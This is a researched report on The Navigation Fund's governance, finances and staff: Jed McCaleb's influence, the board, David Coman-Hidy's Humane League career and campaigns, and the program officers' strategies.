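# The Navigation Fund's leadership and staff: David Coman-Hidy, the program leads and Jed McCaleb's role

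## Jed McCaleb, the board and the founding of the fund

The Navigation Fund is a foundation in Berkeley, California, that makes grants to nonprofits. At its public launch in late 2023, it had five cause areas: farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, climate change, open science (making research and its tools freely available) and Safe AI, a program on making artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. Its money came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. David Coman-Hidy, formerly president of the animal charity The Humane League, became the fund's president in 2023.

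McCaleb is a software developer who launched Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and co-founded Ripple and Stellar, two payment networks with their own currencies. Ripple's founders received 20 billion units of its currency, XRP, a holding worth nearly $80 billion at its peak, according to Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*. Forbes estimated McCaleb's own fortune at about $3.9 billion in March 2026, in *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), available on QOSHE. In 2020 he and his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou, founded the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit separate from The Navigation Fund. He also founded Vast, a company building a commercial space station, and spends several days a week at the company.

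A nonprofit has no owner, so McCaleb does not get to decide how the money is spent merely because it was once his. The board is legally responsible for the organization, oversees the president, and makes the final decisions on budgets and cause areas. The president hires the staff and runs daily operations. Under him, a program officer for each cause area sets its strategy and recommends its grants. A donor has formal authority only if he holds one of these posts or has rights under the governing documents.

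### The legal entity and its endowment

The fund existed before its public launch. Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, an entry in a database of nonprofits' tax returns, dates the legal entity to 2022 and lists two other names for it, Further Future Foundation and Navigation Charitable Fund. Further Future Foundation is probably the original name, since several databases still list the fund's recent figures under Navigation Charitable Fund. For 2022 the fund sent the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) only a Form 990-N, a short electronic notice that the smallest nonprofits can file, so it must have had almost no income that year. GetHoldings' *Navigation Charitable Fund* dates the fund's tax exemption to March 2023.

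The fund received its endowment in 2023, when it took in $1.309 billion in contributions, all from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that manages charitable accounts for wealthy donors. It spent about $5.1 million that year and ended it with $1.308 billion in assets and three employees. Grantable, a service for grant seekers, reproduces figures from the fund's return for 2024. Revenue that year was $19.0 million, all of it investment income, so the fund evidently received no new gift. It spent $39.3 million, including $35.1 million in grants, and held $1.289 billion at the end of the year.

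McCaleb is not named as the donor of the $1.309 billion, probably because the money came through a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants after giving up legal ownership of the money. The published figures do not identify an account. The inference is based on the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's sponsorship of such accounts and Reuters' description of The Navigation Fund as financed by McCaleb.

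If the inference is right, McCaleb's legal control over the money weakened in two stages. A donor who puts cash, shares or cryptocurrency into a donor-advised fund takes the tax deduction immediately, and the sponsoring charity then owns the assets. The donor may advise on grants, and sponsors usually follow the advice but can refuse. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* criticizes these accounts because no rule requires a yearly payout and the money can stay in them for a long time. Once the sponsor makes a grant to another charity, that charity's board controls the money and the donor loses the privilege of advising on it. McCaleb could not have taken the $1.309 billion back after 2023. A written condition on the gift could still have limited its use, but Cause IQ lists its purpose only as "Sciences".

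A large part of the endowment went into computer chips. In October 2023 Reuters reported that Voltage Park, a company wholly owned by the fund, had bought 24,000 Nvidia H100 processors for roughly $500 million and would lease computing capacity to AI developers. Any profit was to go to the fund. ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026), which summarizes a Forbes report, puts the fund's total outlay at $900 million and calls it a grant. The fund almost certainly recorded the money as an investment instead, because its expenses for 2023 and 2024 together came to less than $45 million.

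On that figure, more than two-thirds of the endowment was in one company, Voltage Park. The fund's 2024 investment income is consistent with this, at only 1.5 percent of total assets but nearly 5 percent of the assets outside Voltage Park, which is about what US Treasury bills paid that year. Voltage Park has since merged with Lightning AI, a cloud platform for building AI applications. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Voltage Park, announced the completed merger on January 21, 2026 and put the combined value at over $2.5 billion. The fund was to hold a "significant stake" in the new company, according to ChainCatcher. The $1.29 billion is a balance-sheet value from before the merger, and the fund's current value depends considerably on the price of shares in the merged company, which is private.

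The tax returns are a poor guide to which groups the staff chose to fund. For 2023 the fund described grants to 36 nonprofits (five working on climate, 14 on criminal justice and 17 on farm animals), but Cause IQ shows only two direct recipients: Food System Innovations, with $2.375 million, and Vanguard Charitable, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, with $1.75 million. The simplest explanation is regranting, in which the fund gives money to another organization that passes it on. The pattern continued as the sums grew. Impala's *NAVIGATION CHARITABLE FUND* lists $17.1 million for Vanguard Charitable and $16.6 million for the Humane America Animal Foundation, together 86 percent of the total it tracks. New York University is third, with $5 million.

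### Private foundation or public charity

Secondary pages disagree about whether the fund is a public charity or a private foundation, the two categories of charity in US tax law. Eevee🔹 calls it a private foundation in *The Navigation Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grantable labels the fund's 2024 return a Form 990-PF, the yearly tax return for private foundations.

The fund is a public charity, however. Its return for 2023 was an ordinary Form 990, which private foundations may not use. Cause IQ gives November 15, 2024 as the date the IRS received it. GetHoldings also classifies the fund as a public charity. Grantable's label is probably a template default, since its page leaves blank the entries for qualifying distributions and distributable amount, both of which a private foundation has to calculate. "Foundation" is still a fair everyday word for what the fund does.

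This status gives the fund's board more freedom than a private foundation's board has. A private foundation must pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year, which would be about $64 million for the fund. The fund's grants in 2024 came to 2.7 percent of its assets. Tax law also generally stops a private foundation from holding more than a fifth of a business, so the fund would have had difficulty owning Voltage Park outright if it were one.

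The Navigation Fund counts as a public charity even though its money comes from one source. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) describes the tests for this status. How the money reached the fund probably matters, because a gift from one public charity to another generally counts in full as public support, even if the money came from a single donor's account. New organizations also have five years before they must pass the numerical test. The fund's Schedule A would show which ground it relies on.

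### The board, 2023 to 2026

The fund listed four board members on its Form 990 for 2024 and paid none of them. A charity has to list everyone who sat on its board at any time in the year.

| Board member | Position in 2024 | Hours a week | Evidence for a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemay Chou | Chair | 1.5 | Chairperson on Astera's website, November 2026 |
| Jeff Gramm | Member | 1.5 | None |
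| Jen Pahlka | Member | 0.5 | None |
| Randall O'Reilly | Member until July 2024 | 1 | Left the board |

Chou and O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, were among the leaders the fund presented at its launch in 2023. Chou has a doctorate in molecular cell biology from the University of California, Berkeley, was an assistant professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and is co-founder and chief executive of the research company Arcadia Science. Astera still described her as chairperson of The Navigation Fund in November 2026. Pahlka is best known for founding Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology. She and Gramm both served in 2024, but there is no record of when they joined.

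Grantable last updated its data in April 2026 and has no return later than the one for 2024. This is expected, because the fund's return for 2023 reached the IRS in mid-November 2024, and on the same timetable the return for 2025 would not have arrived until November 2026. Chou's chairmanship is thus well documented to the end of 2026, but the other two seats could have changed hands since 2024.

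After O'Reilly left, the board's members reported a combined three and a half hours of work a week, compared with 40 for Coman-Hidy, who was paid $360,904 in 2024. These are rough averages, and boards tend to do their work in a few long meetings. Even so, the members would have had enough time to approve a budget and question the president about strategy, but very little to study individual grants.

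### How far McCaleb decides

McCaleb is not on the 2024 list, and Reuters reported in October 2023 that he did not operate the fund or Voltage Park or sit on either board. He therefore had no vote at the launch or in the following year. This evidence doesn't show who picks the board. Some nonprofits let a founder or an outside body appoint directors. Form 990 includes a question about this, but neither Cause IQ nor Grantable reproduces the fund's answer. The right to appoint directors would give McCaleb a good deal of control without a seat.

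Influence through the chair is easier to see, since Chou is married to McCaleb and the two present their philanthropy as a joint undertaking. In 2025 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. In their letter, *Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb* (2025), they write that they are giving away "the vast majority of our wealth during our lifetime" and that they look for problems "stuck in the gaps" between market and government. They do not mention the fund, but its staff use similar language. *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*, a February 2026 version of the fund's home page, stresses risky projects that other funders overlook, and Jesse Marks, the program officer for farm animal welfare, has remarked on the funders' willingness to take risks.

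A shared taste for risk does not mean that anyone gave an instruction, and Coman-Hidy and his staff may well have developed it on their own. Chou's formal power is also limited, because she needs the vote of one colleague to carry a decision on the three-member board. She has probably discussed the fund with her husband, but no public document shows that his view changed a grant.

It is harder to tell who chose the cause areas. Two of the five areas at the launch, Safe AI and open science, are close to McCaleb and Chou's own work, and farm animal welfare is close to Coman-Hidy's earlier career. The donors and the president seem to have drawn up the list together, though nobody has published an account of how it was chosen. The later changes don't show who decided. The Navigation Fund listed four areas on its home page in November 2025, without Safe AI, and by February 2026 it had removed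 open science too. If the donors dictated the list, one might expect them to drop their own subjects last, but they may equally have preferred to keep those subjects at Astera, where they can direct the work in person.

Astera did reorganize around these subjects at about that time. On February 23, 2026, McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that it would concentrate on intelligence, both biological and artificial, and on AI-enabled life sciences. They separated Astera's foundation, which provides administration and long-term money, from its technical divisions, and gave each division a leader with "CEO-like authority". That foundation is part of Astera, with Chou as its president. The announcement does not mention The Navigation Fund, so it doesn't show that the fund's program officers have the same freedom. It is better evidence of where McCaleb's attention goes.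 Two days later, McCaleb (2026) wrote in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that Astera had committed more than $1 billion over a decade to its work on neuroscience and artificial general intelligence, which he leads as chief executive. Together with Vast, this work leaves him little time for grants to animal charities.

Voltage Park is the best reason to suspect that McCaleb had a larger role. The new charity put most of its endowment into AI chips before most of its staff had arrived. This was the biggest financial decision the fund has made, and it was in McCaleb's field. The board may have made it without him, as an investment that could also help researchers short of computing power. Still, the donor's interest in AI explains the choice more easily than the fund's work on prisons, farm animals or the climate does.

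Any leverage McCaleb has from being able to give again is probably modest for now. By February 2026 the fund was granting over $60 million a year. At that rate, $1.29 billion would last about two decades even without investment returns, provided the fund can turn its stake in Lightning AI into cash.

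## David Coman-Hidy's path from The Humane League to the fund

Coman-Hidy runs the fund day to day. His published biographies list no foundation job before 2023. He spent more than eleven years at The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against the treatment of animals on factory farms. He joined when it had one other worker, led it from 2013 and left in 2022.

### From local organizer to president

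Coman-Hidy had planned to go into party politics. He studied political communication at Emerson College in Boston and worked on political campaigns. In Responsible Eating and Living's *David Coman-Hidy and Julia Barnard*, he told the radio host Caryn Hartglass in spring 2015 that he had burned out and come to see the work as mostly careerism. He had become a vegetarian in high school, largely because his girlfriend was one, and a vegan in college after reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He described his thinking as utilitarian, meaning he judges an action by how much suffering it prevents.

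Nick Cooney founded The Humane League in 2005 and for years ran it from Philadelphia with only volunteers to help. He eventually raised enough money to pay one person to do the same work in Boston, and Coman-Hidy took the job in late 2010. He handed out leaflets, spoke in high schools and organized student campaigns to get dining halls to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Most of these campaigns took a few months. The one at Harvard took 13 months, and the university gave in after the campaigners contacted some of its biggest donors, as he recalled in a 2022 conversation published by The Humane League.

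He took charge of the charity in 2013, in his early twenties. Its biography of him calls him president from 2013 to 2022, but he was still executive director in the 2015 interview and had become president by July 2018. Probably only his title changed.

The charity grew quickly under him. By spring 2015 it was about to have staff in 11 metropolitan areas, as well as full-time campaigners working on national companies. In 2018 it had a yearly budget of $7.4 million and staff in Mexico, Britain and Japan. When he left in 2022 it employed well over 100 people. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, which made a grant for the charity's campaign against cages.

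### How a corporate campaign works

The Humane League's main method is the corporate campaign, which puts public pressure on a company until it changes a particular practice. Coman-Hidy has taught the method to other advocates, for instance in the Reducetarian Foundation's podcast episode *How To Implement Corporate Campaigns*.

The Humane League starts a campaign by choosing a company. It looked for the one whose agreement would make its competitors give in soonest, which was not necessarily the one that used the most animals. Coman-Hidy and Andrea Gunn, then the charity's executive vice president, described this rule in July 2018 to Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities. Once the charity has chosen a company, staff ask it for a specific policy, usually in a private meeting. A coalition of animal groups wrote a single policy for chickens raised for meat, so that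 every company received the same request. Some companies agree at this stage.

If the company refuses or stalls, the campaigners raise the pressure in steps. Carley Betts of the Open Wing Alliance, The Humane League's international coalition, described a typical sequence in *2025 Highlights*, an episode of the animal advocacy podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp. Campaigners might publish a report comparing the company with its rivals, then start a petition, hold protests, flood its social media and contact its board members. In the hardest cases, advocates have also recruited celebrities and filed shareholder resolutions, according to Open Philanthropy. Vicky Bond, who succeeded Coman-Hidy, thinks this works because many employees already want the change, and the senior executive blocking it gives way once refusal brings bad publicity.

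The company then publishes a pledge with a deadline, and the campaign ends. Afterwards the charity has to check that the company keeps the pledge, which can take years.

The campaign against Sodexo, a catering company that runs hundreds of campus dining halls in the United States, went through most of these steps. The Humane League had been persuading universities one at a time. In late 2014 or early 2015 it turned to the companies that run the cafeterias, and asked Sodexo to stop buying whole and liquid eggs from hens in battery cages, the small wire cages then standard in the industry. Coman-Hidy told Responsible Eating and Living that Sodexo's purchases accounted for about one in every 300 laying hens in the country.

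Sodexo agreed after a little over two months, much faster than Harvard had. It also published a wider animal welfare policy, covering practices such as removing cattle's horns without painkillers. Within weeks its competitor Aramark made a similar commitment, followed by Compass, the largest of the three. By his estimate, the three companies used the eggs of more than three million hens a year. The companies were to phase out cages over several years because many of the farms that would supply the eggs did not exist yet.

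These figures come from a campaigner and count pledges, not whether they were kept. In 2018 he and Gunn told Animal Charity Evaluators that The Humane League was only beginning to work out how to enforce pledges in the United States, and called the best way to do it "a very open strategic question". By 2022 Bond was describing a general shift from winning new pledges to enforcing old ones.

National figures give a rough idea of how well companies kept their pledges. Brulliard reported in *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* (2016) that nearly 200 American companies, which together bought half of the country's eggs, had promised to use only cage-free eggs by 2025. According to Coman-Hidy's Humane League farewell email, *Celebrating 11 years at THL, and a new beginning* (2022), fewer than 5 percent of American laying hens lived outside cages when he started, and more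 than 33 percent did when he left. The Humane League's Dan Shannon wrote to supporters in 2025 that the share had reached 45.7 percent that year.

That is close to half, but company pledges don't account for all of it. Nine states had banned cages by 2022, and those laws would have moved some hens out of cages anyway. More companies had also made pledges since 2016, so full compliance should have pushed the share well above half. The campaigns probably changed the egg industry a great deal, but many companies still missed their deadlines.

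Campaigns for chickens raised for meat had a similar start. Nearly 100 companies signed the coalition's policy in a little over a year, and in July 2018 the British branch took four hours to win a campaign it had planned to run for a month. But Bond said in 2022 that the charity still needed to see the kind of progress on farms it had seen for laying hens.

### The Open Wing Alliance

The cage-free campaign soon went abroad. Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* opens in September 2016 with Aaron Ross, one of the charity's first organizers, meeting executives of the supermarket chain Carrefour near Paris.

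Coman-Hidy did not want The Humane League to open an office in every country. Outside Mexico, Japan and Britain, the charity looked for existing local groups and brought them into the Open Wing Alliance, he and Gunn told Animal Charity Evaluators. It had its own staff in Japan and Britain because no other group there did the same work, and in Mexico because it filled what he and Gunn considered an important role. Alliance members received guidebooks and free training from the charity's staff. They met at regional summits and a global one to agree on which companies to approach, and some received grants. The staff judged these grantees by separate criteria, which combined numbers with their own assessment of how each group was doing.

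American campaigners' experience did not always apply abroad, and they learned to pass questions that baffled them to a colleague in a country more like the one where the local group worked. This was often Ana Ortega, who ran the Mexican office. But the charity usually had no interests of its own in a region, which made it easier to bring local groups together.

According to *Humane League*, a profile by the watchdog group InfluenceWatch, the alliance gave $84,000 in grants to four organizations in 2017 and more than $2 million to 36 in 2025, after Coman-Hidy had left. The alliance had nearly 100 members in 2022, and Animal Grantmakers' *2026 conference speakers* puts the number at over 90.

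This prepared him to run a foundation, since he had to choose groups, judge their progress and fund work he did not control. But The Navigation Fund gave away about 400 times as much in 2024 as the alliance did in 2017, and in several fields he had never worked in.

He also knew what it was like to receive large grants. When he and Gunn were asked in 2018 about the charity's weaknesses, they first named its limited capacity. Grants had paid for new programs faster than it could hire staff to support them, and it had to grow from two fundraisers to six in one year. Everyone worked remotely, which saved money but slowed training and changes. They called it "a very white organization" and admitted that they had not found a good way to widen the applicant pool. They also wanted more small donors so that the charity would not depend on a few big ones.

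### Welfare reform and abolition

Animal advocates have long argued about whether to seek better conditions for farm animals. Abolitionists believe that using animals for food is wrong however well farmers treat them, and that advocates should ask only for an end to it. They object that partial reforms lead people to see the remaining practices as acceptable. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs may think the problem is solved, and the company earns praise for a product that still involves killing hens.

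Hartglass put a version of this to Coman-Hidy in 2015, when she asked about Meatless Mondays, a campaign to have schools serve no meat one day a week. Some vegans thought it sent the wrong message. He replied that the programs his staff had won in Philadelphia, Boston and part of Baltimore County changed more than two million school meals a year, and that sparing animals was reason enough for the campaign. He also expected small steps to lead to larger ones. He argued that a student who had grown up with Meatless Mondays would be more open to a leaflet about veganism than one who had never thought about the subject. He had given up meat that way himself, first on Mondays and then on all weekdays.

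He saw no alternative with large institutions, because no school system would agree to go entirely vegan and "you have to work with what you can win". He still accepted part of the abolitionist worry. The Humane League avoided calling any egg humane, and its campaigns only condemned the cage. He also argued that cage-free eggs cost more, which makes egg substitutes more competitive. When England's ban on battery cages raised prices, he said, many fast-food restaurants took eggs out of their breakfast sandwiches.

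Much of this dispute depends on the factual question of whether reforms make people more or less willing to go further. Coman-Hidy said there was a lot of evidence for small steps but named none of it in the interview. The argument about price is stronger, because people generally buy less of something when it costs more, though he didn't estimate how much less. Neither argument would persuade an abolitionist who thinks it wrong in principle to negotiate over how to treat animals that are going to be killed, because Coman-Hidy's case is based entirely on consequences.

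Coman-Hidy did not oppose vegan advocacy, and in 2015 he estimated that it made up roughly 95 percent of the charity's spending. By 2018 the local offices had moved half of their time to the campaign for meat chickens, and he and Gunn considered this readiness to switch one of the charity's main strengths. They thought a strategy was promising if it filled a gap left by other groups and the charity could pursue it aggressively. They said that if ballot measures against cages in California and Massachusetts succeeded and survived in court, they would put more effort into such measures. If not, the case for corporate campaigns would be stronger.

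Coman-Hidy was looking for gaps to fill at least five years before he worked for The Navigation Fund, so the fund's interest in overlooked projects did not necessarily come from McCaleb and Chou.

### Leaving The Humane League and joining the fund

Coman-Hidy's last day at The Humane League was April 8, 2022. In his farewell email he wrote that he would work on "big picture projects for the animal protection movement", focusing on helping smaller organizations raise money and grow. Three days later the charity announced Vicky Bond as its first female president (Wisner, 2022, *Dr. Vicky Bond Becomes First Female President of The Humane League*). Bond, a veterinarian, had led the British branch since 2017, while it grew from two people to nearly 30. She has since described Coman-Hidy as a mentor who also chaired the board.

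By the following March he was a partner at Sharpen Strategy, where he coached animal advocacy organizations, according to the How I Learned to Love Shrimp episode *David Coman-Hidy on welfare vs abolitionism and promising strategies to help animals* (2023). This was close to what he had said he would do. In the episode he returned to the argument over abolition and discussed what animal advocates could learn from other social movements.

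He joined the fund later that year, most likely in the autumn. Cause IQ lists his 2023 pay as $80,062, a little under three months' worth at his 2024 rate. This suggests he started in early October, though he could have started earlier on lower pay or part-time. Nobody has published an account of how he met McCaleb or why the donors chose him.

The returns for 2023 and 2024 list Coman-Hidy as president. The podcast introduced him without a title, as "from The Navigation Fund", in April 2025 and again in its first episode of 2026. The host gave several other guests' new employers in the 2026 episode, so he probably would have mentioned it if Coman-Hidy had moved. Coman-Hidy is probably still president in December 2026, but the firm evidence for the title ends with 2024.

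### What he has said as a funder

His fullest public remarks since joining the fund are about politics. He was one of five guests on How I Learned to Love Shrimp's *50th Episode Special* (2025), in which leaders of the movement discussed what had changed in the past two years and what advocates should do next. He pointed to the growth of work on laws and regulation. Corporate campaigns still took most of the movement's money and time, he said, but he thought lasting change would require serious work with legislatures and governments.

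He acknowledged that a campaign to end cages across the European Union had shown wide public support but had not secured a law, and that many groups there had turned to national governments. He considered the effort to win public funding for alternatives to meat the most exciting political work in the United States. Local attempts to ban factory farms had failed, but he still approved of the experiments.

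He credited the shift partly to funders who had got to know lawmakers. He thought that two years earlier, a charity would have found it much easier to raise money for persuading individuals to go vegan than for lobbying. He described the movement as small enough for about a dozen people to change its direction. He is presumably one of them, as president of a foundation that pays for this work, and his comments can influence the trend as well as describe it because charities tend to propose what funders say they want.

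In September 2025 he joined the podcast's interview with David Cole, a Georgetown law professor who has studied the campaigns for gun rights and same-sex marriage. Cole suggested that vegetarianism could help the movement politically, because people vote according to their identity. Coman-Hidy saw the appeal but worried that a movement that expects its members to be vegetarian shuts out most of the people who agree with it. He pointed out that many people who would never give up meat would vote to ban battery cages. Cole agreed that the movement needed to reach more people, and said gay rights campaigners had won by gaining support outside their own community.

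There are no known public remarks by Coman-Hidy about AI.

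## The first hiring round and the program officers, 2023 to 2024

Coman-Hidy had very few colleagues at first, and the fund was advertising six jobs when it launched in November 2023. Vincent Weisser reported the terms in *The Navigation Fund launched + is hiring a program officer* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

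### The launch advertisement

Weisser named four leaders: Coman-Hidy, Chou, O'Reilly and Andrea Gunn. The fund was looking for a director of operations, a grants and operations coordinator, and program officers for climate, criminal justice reform, open science and Safe AI. His headline was about the Safe AI post, a full-time, fully remote job with pay starting at $200,000. The 2024 tax return suggests the fund paid its other program officers similar amounts.

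The headline also listed $20 million a year for the Safe AI officer to distribute. This may be a mix-up, since the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the fund gives the same figure as the yearly target for all cause areas combined.

None of the six jobs was in farm animal welfare, although that was one of the five cause areas. Coman-Hidy and Gunn both came from The Humane League and could judge grants in that area themselves. They probably also chose most of the 2023 grants, perhaps with outside advice, because the program officers whose start dates are public arrived in spring 2024.

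It is unclear how widely the fund searched. In *Open positions*, a user called paigem (2023) shared the open science and climate jobs on November 3 with the forum of Pangeo, a community of scientists who work with large climate and earth datasets. But one reader of Weisser's post wondered why hardly anyone had mentioned the fund as a source of money, and another noticed that the job listings had already disappeared.

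### Who took the jobs

Gunn was already one of the fund's leaders when the advertisement appeared, and the 2024 return lists her as executive vice president. She had held the same title at The Humane League, where she was still Coman-Hidy's deputy in July 2019, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy and Andrea Gunn of The Humane League*. Having run a large charity together must have made the start easier for them, but it also meant that the fund's top managers had much more experience with farm animals than with its other four subjects.

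Kristen Diederich was grants and operations director in 2024, according to Grantable. Her title combines parts of the two operations jobs the fund advertised, so it may have merged them, or hired her for one and promoted her. No public account of her earlier career is known.

Erin Keith, the program officer for criminal justice reform, is a lawyer who was managing policy counsel at the Detroit Justice Center. She led the center's work on legislation and had earlier represented poor and formerly imprisoned clients there. Before joining the center, she held a fellowship in juvenile defense at Georgetown, where she had also studied law. Judging from her 2024 pay, she probably joined the fund in the first half of that year.

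One of the grants Keith has spoken about went to Michigan, her home ground. Around the start of 2025, the Michigan Justice Fund, a group of 17 funders that tries to reduce imprisonment in the state, announced that The Navigation Fund and another new member had together contributed $1.25 million. In the Community Foundation for Southeast Michigan's *Michigan Justice Fund Marks Five Years of Transforming Criminal Legal Reform*, Keith described the aim as ending mass incarceration and letting communities lead public safety work. Her former employer was not among the seven organizations that received grants in the round announced at the same time.

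Karthik Ram, the open science officer, has a doctorate in ecology and evolution. In 2011 he co-founded rOpenSci, which builds and reviews research software, and he led it for nearly 13 years. He announced on March 29, 2024 that he was leaving, without mentioning a new job. The Org's *Karthik Ram* lists April as his start date at the fund and shows that he kept his research post at the University of California, Berkeley. The fund, however, reported that he worked 40 hours a week.

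Ram had learned at rOpenSci how hard it is to keep research software going. In rOpenSci (2024), his farewell message, he recalled that the group first built the tools it thought researchers needed most, but could not keep this up and began around 2014 to develop software with researchers. The fund took on a similar problem in his first year there, when it granted 2i2c, a nonprofit that runs online computing services for researchers, about $1.5 million over two years to work out how to support itself.

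The climate lead is harder to trace. Grantable's *Climate Change Grants*, a listing the site has tracked since April 2026, names Liam St Louis as the program officer. He does not appear on the fund's 2024 return, but this doesn't prove that the post was vacant. A charity has to list its board, officers and most senior managers, but only the five best-paid of its other employees who earned more than $100,000 that year. Someone who joined late in 2024 could easily have earned less. St Louis may also have started after 2024 or replaced an earlier officer.

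His program pays for research on, and public discussion of, contentious emergency measures against warming, such as reflecting sunlight away from the earth or stabilizing Antarctic glaciers. It does not pay for carrying out these measures or advocating their use. The program also supports work on threats to the move away from fossil fuels, including political polarization and cuts to research on clean technology.

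### How Marks moved from campaigning to funding

Jesse Marks, the program officer for farm animal welfare, has given the fullest account of the job in *Jesse Marks on becoming a major grant maker, The Navigation Fund*, an interview with the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp. He had started about seven months earlier, in May 2024. Before joining, he spent ten years at Animals Australia and five at Mercy For Animals, and managed teams in five countries.

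One of Marks's old campaigns seems to have influenced what he wanted to fund. In 2011 Animals Australia was campaigning against live animal exports. Thousands of people came to protests, and so many called the Department of Agriculture that its phone line went down. The charity's lobbyists knew which messages would move politicians, so Marks and his colleagues sometimes tried to control what supporters said and did. When hundreds of supporters wrote to ask for a rally, he thought he had more important things to do. He now wishes he had done more to encourage them, because new groups and leaders emerged from that period.

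His strategy for the fund began with how long different kinds of work take. A corporate campaign might win a policy in two to six months, but he had worked on campaigns for new laws that lasted ten years or more. The donors were willing to wait and take risks, so he decided to invest in the movement's long-term power, meaning its influence over how people talk about farm animals, the number of people ready to act, and its ability to get decisions from governments. He chose young people and elites as the most important audiences.

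He also studied what other funders were paying for. Some groups had money for their campaigns but could use more to build lasting support. Others had outgrown small grants but were not yet big enough to absorb several million dollars at once, and Marks thought the fund could help them grow to that point. He also gave money to organizations that train and support other groups.

The fund has filled at least one funding gap outside this strategy. When Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding wild animal welfare work, The Navigation Fund stepped in with funding. In the comments on *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, a reader said this gave the field time to find other money. The post's author was impressed that such a new fund had changed course so fast, but worried that people would think the problem was over. There is no public record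 of who at the fund made the decision.

### Choosing regions

In his first year, Marks put the most money into Europe. The fund committed $7.8 million over two years to organizations there, according to Farmed Animal Funders' *EU Policy Portfolio*, a proposal to donors that lists Marks as one of two contacts. This was probably more regranting, because nearly all of the fund's direct grants in 2024 went to recipients in three American states.

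Marks expected European reforms to affect other regions. Many multinational food companies are based in Europe and buy from farms around the world. If the European Union applied welfare standards to imports, it could change how farmers raise chickens in Brazil or shrimp in Vietnam. He also thought success in one country convinces campaigners in others that change is possible, though they can't simply copy the methods.

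He was less sure what would work in Asia and parts of Latin America. Corporate campaigns depend on a few large companies buying most of the food. In Indonesia and Mexico, he roughly estimated, 80 to 90 percent of food goes through informal markets, where products are very hard to trace back to a farm. A pledge from half the big food companies would therefore affect far fewer animals there than in the United States. Lucas Alvarenga, a colleague at Mercy For Animals, had convinced him of this.

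He planned to spend more in both regions in 2025, partly to find out what works. He was willing to fund untested methods anywhere, but most of the money would go where he was already fairly confident of progress.

### Saying no

Much of the job is turning down good projects. The book *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* gave Marks the idea that a funder should choose a limited set of actions that reinforce one another. He found it painful to publish a list of what he would not support. According to Grantable's *Farm Animal Welfare Grants*, the program excludes farm sanctuaries and campaigns to change individual diets. It currently gives low priority to alternative proteins and to getting institutions to serve more plant-based food.

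These choices are some evidence that Marks had real freedom to set the strategy, because they depart from Coman-Hidy's support for Meatless Mondays and for public funding of alternatives to meat. However, lobbying for such funding might still qualify as policy work. The program officers run their grants on different schedules. Marks has three rounds a year, St Louis makes grants all year, and in 2025 the open science program invited applications from researchers worldwide for projects using artificial intelligence, according to Research Connect.

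Marks's own program works by invitation. He considers similar projects together to compare them, then invites groups to apply. They fill in a short questionnaire and can send documents they already have. The fund reviews the applications internally. Groups he doesn't know can introduce themselves through a form on the website. Staff read the submissions once a quarter, and a reply may take days, months or years.

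The main limit on all this is his time. About a month after he started, he went to a four-day conference, met about 40 people and turned away at least as many. He was soon spending hours writing to tell people he would talk to them later, which left less time for writing up grants, and he eventually replied more slowly. A new fund has more of this work than an established one. He guessed that about 80 percent of an established funder's grants might be renewals, whereas he had to assess nearly every group for the first time.

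### Why hire practitioners

The Navigation Fund's home page describes it as "led by practitioners with clear, experience-driven views on how change happens". Keith, Marks and Ram fit that description, since each had worked for years in the field they now fund.

The best argument for this is that practitioners know how projects go wrong. Marks knew from experience that American campaigners had moved on to chickens raised for meat before companies had kept their cage-free pledges, a mistake he had also made. He had met groups who wanted to copy the meat chicken campaigns because they seemed to be going well in Europe or the United States, and he could tell them where those campaigns had stalled. A funder without his background would have had to learn this from applicants, who have a reason to leave it out.

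That was also his biggest worry about taking the job. He feared that people would be less honest with him once he controlled money, because grantees are tempted to give funders a rosy picture. He tries to counter this by telling people that he finds problems reassuring. As a manager, he was more alarmed by staff who told him everything was perfect than by those who admitted they were struggling. One of the podcast's hosts thought former activists had an advantage here, since they know what it is like to apply for money. This probably helps, but applicants will believe they can be candid only if they see groups admit to failures and still have their grants renewed.

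Marks's experience can also mislead him. He said every new region had required a crash course, and that groups had sometimes succeeded where his intuition was clearly wrong. His mistakes matter more now that he has money to give. The same host recalled that when funding for work on fish became available, many groups rushed toward it and some lost their focus on hens. Marks has advised more than one group to do less, and he doesn't want anyone to start a project just to please him.

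He also worried about losing touch with activism. He arrived early at one conference to help set up, but admitted that doing this once a year was not enough.

Another risk, which he did not raise, is favoritism. The animal movement is small, and a program officer who has worked in it for 15 years will often have to judge friends and former colleagues. An invitation-only process increases this risk because groups he already knows are more likely to be invited.

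### Staff changes since 2024

The fund is not known to have announced a second general hiring round. The clearest changes come from the end of the Safe AI and open science programs. No public source names anyone who filled the advertised Safe AI post. Grantable's *Open Science Grants* directs readers to a successor to the open science program at Astera. Ram may have moved there, but neither organization is known to have announced it, and The Org's undated profile still lists him at the fund.

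The evidence for the staff is of very different ages:

| Staff member | Title | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Gunn | Executive vice president | Tax return for 2024 |
| Kristen Diederich | Grants and operations director | Tax return for 2024 |
| Erin Keith | Program officer, criminal justice reform | Grantee announcement, around the start of 2025 |
| Jesse Marks | Program officer, farm animal welfare | Grant listing, 2026 |
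| Liam St Louis | Program officer, climate change | Grant listing, 2026 |
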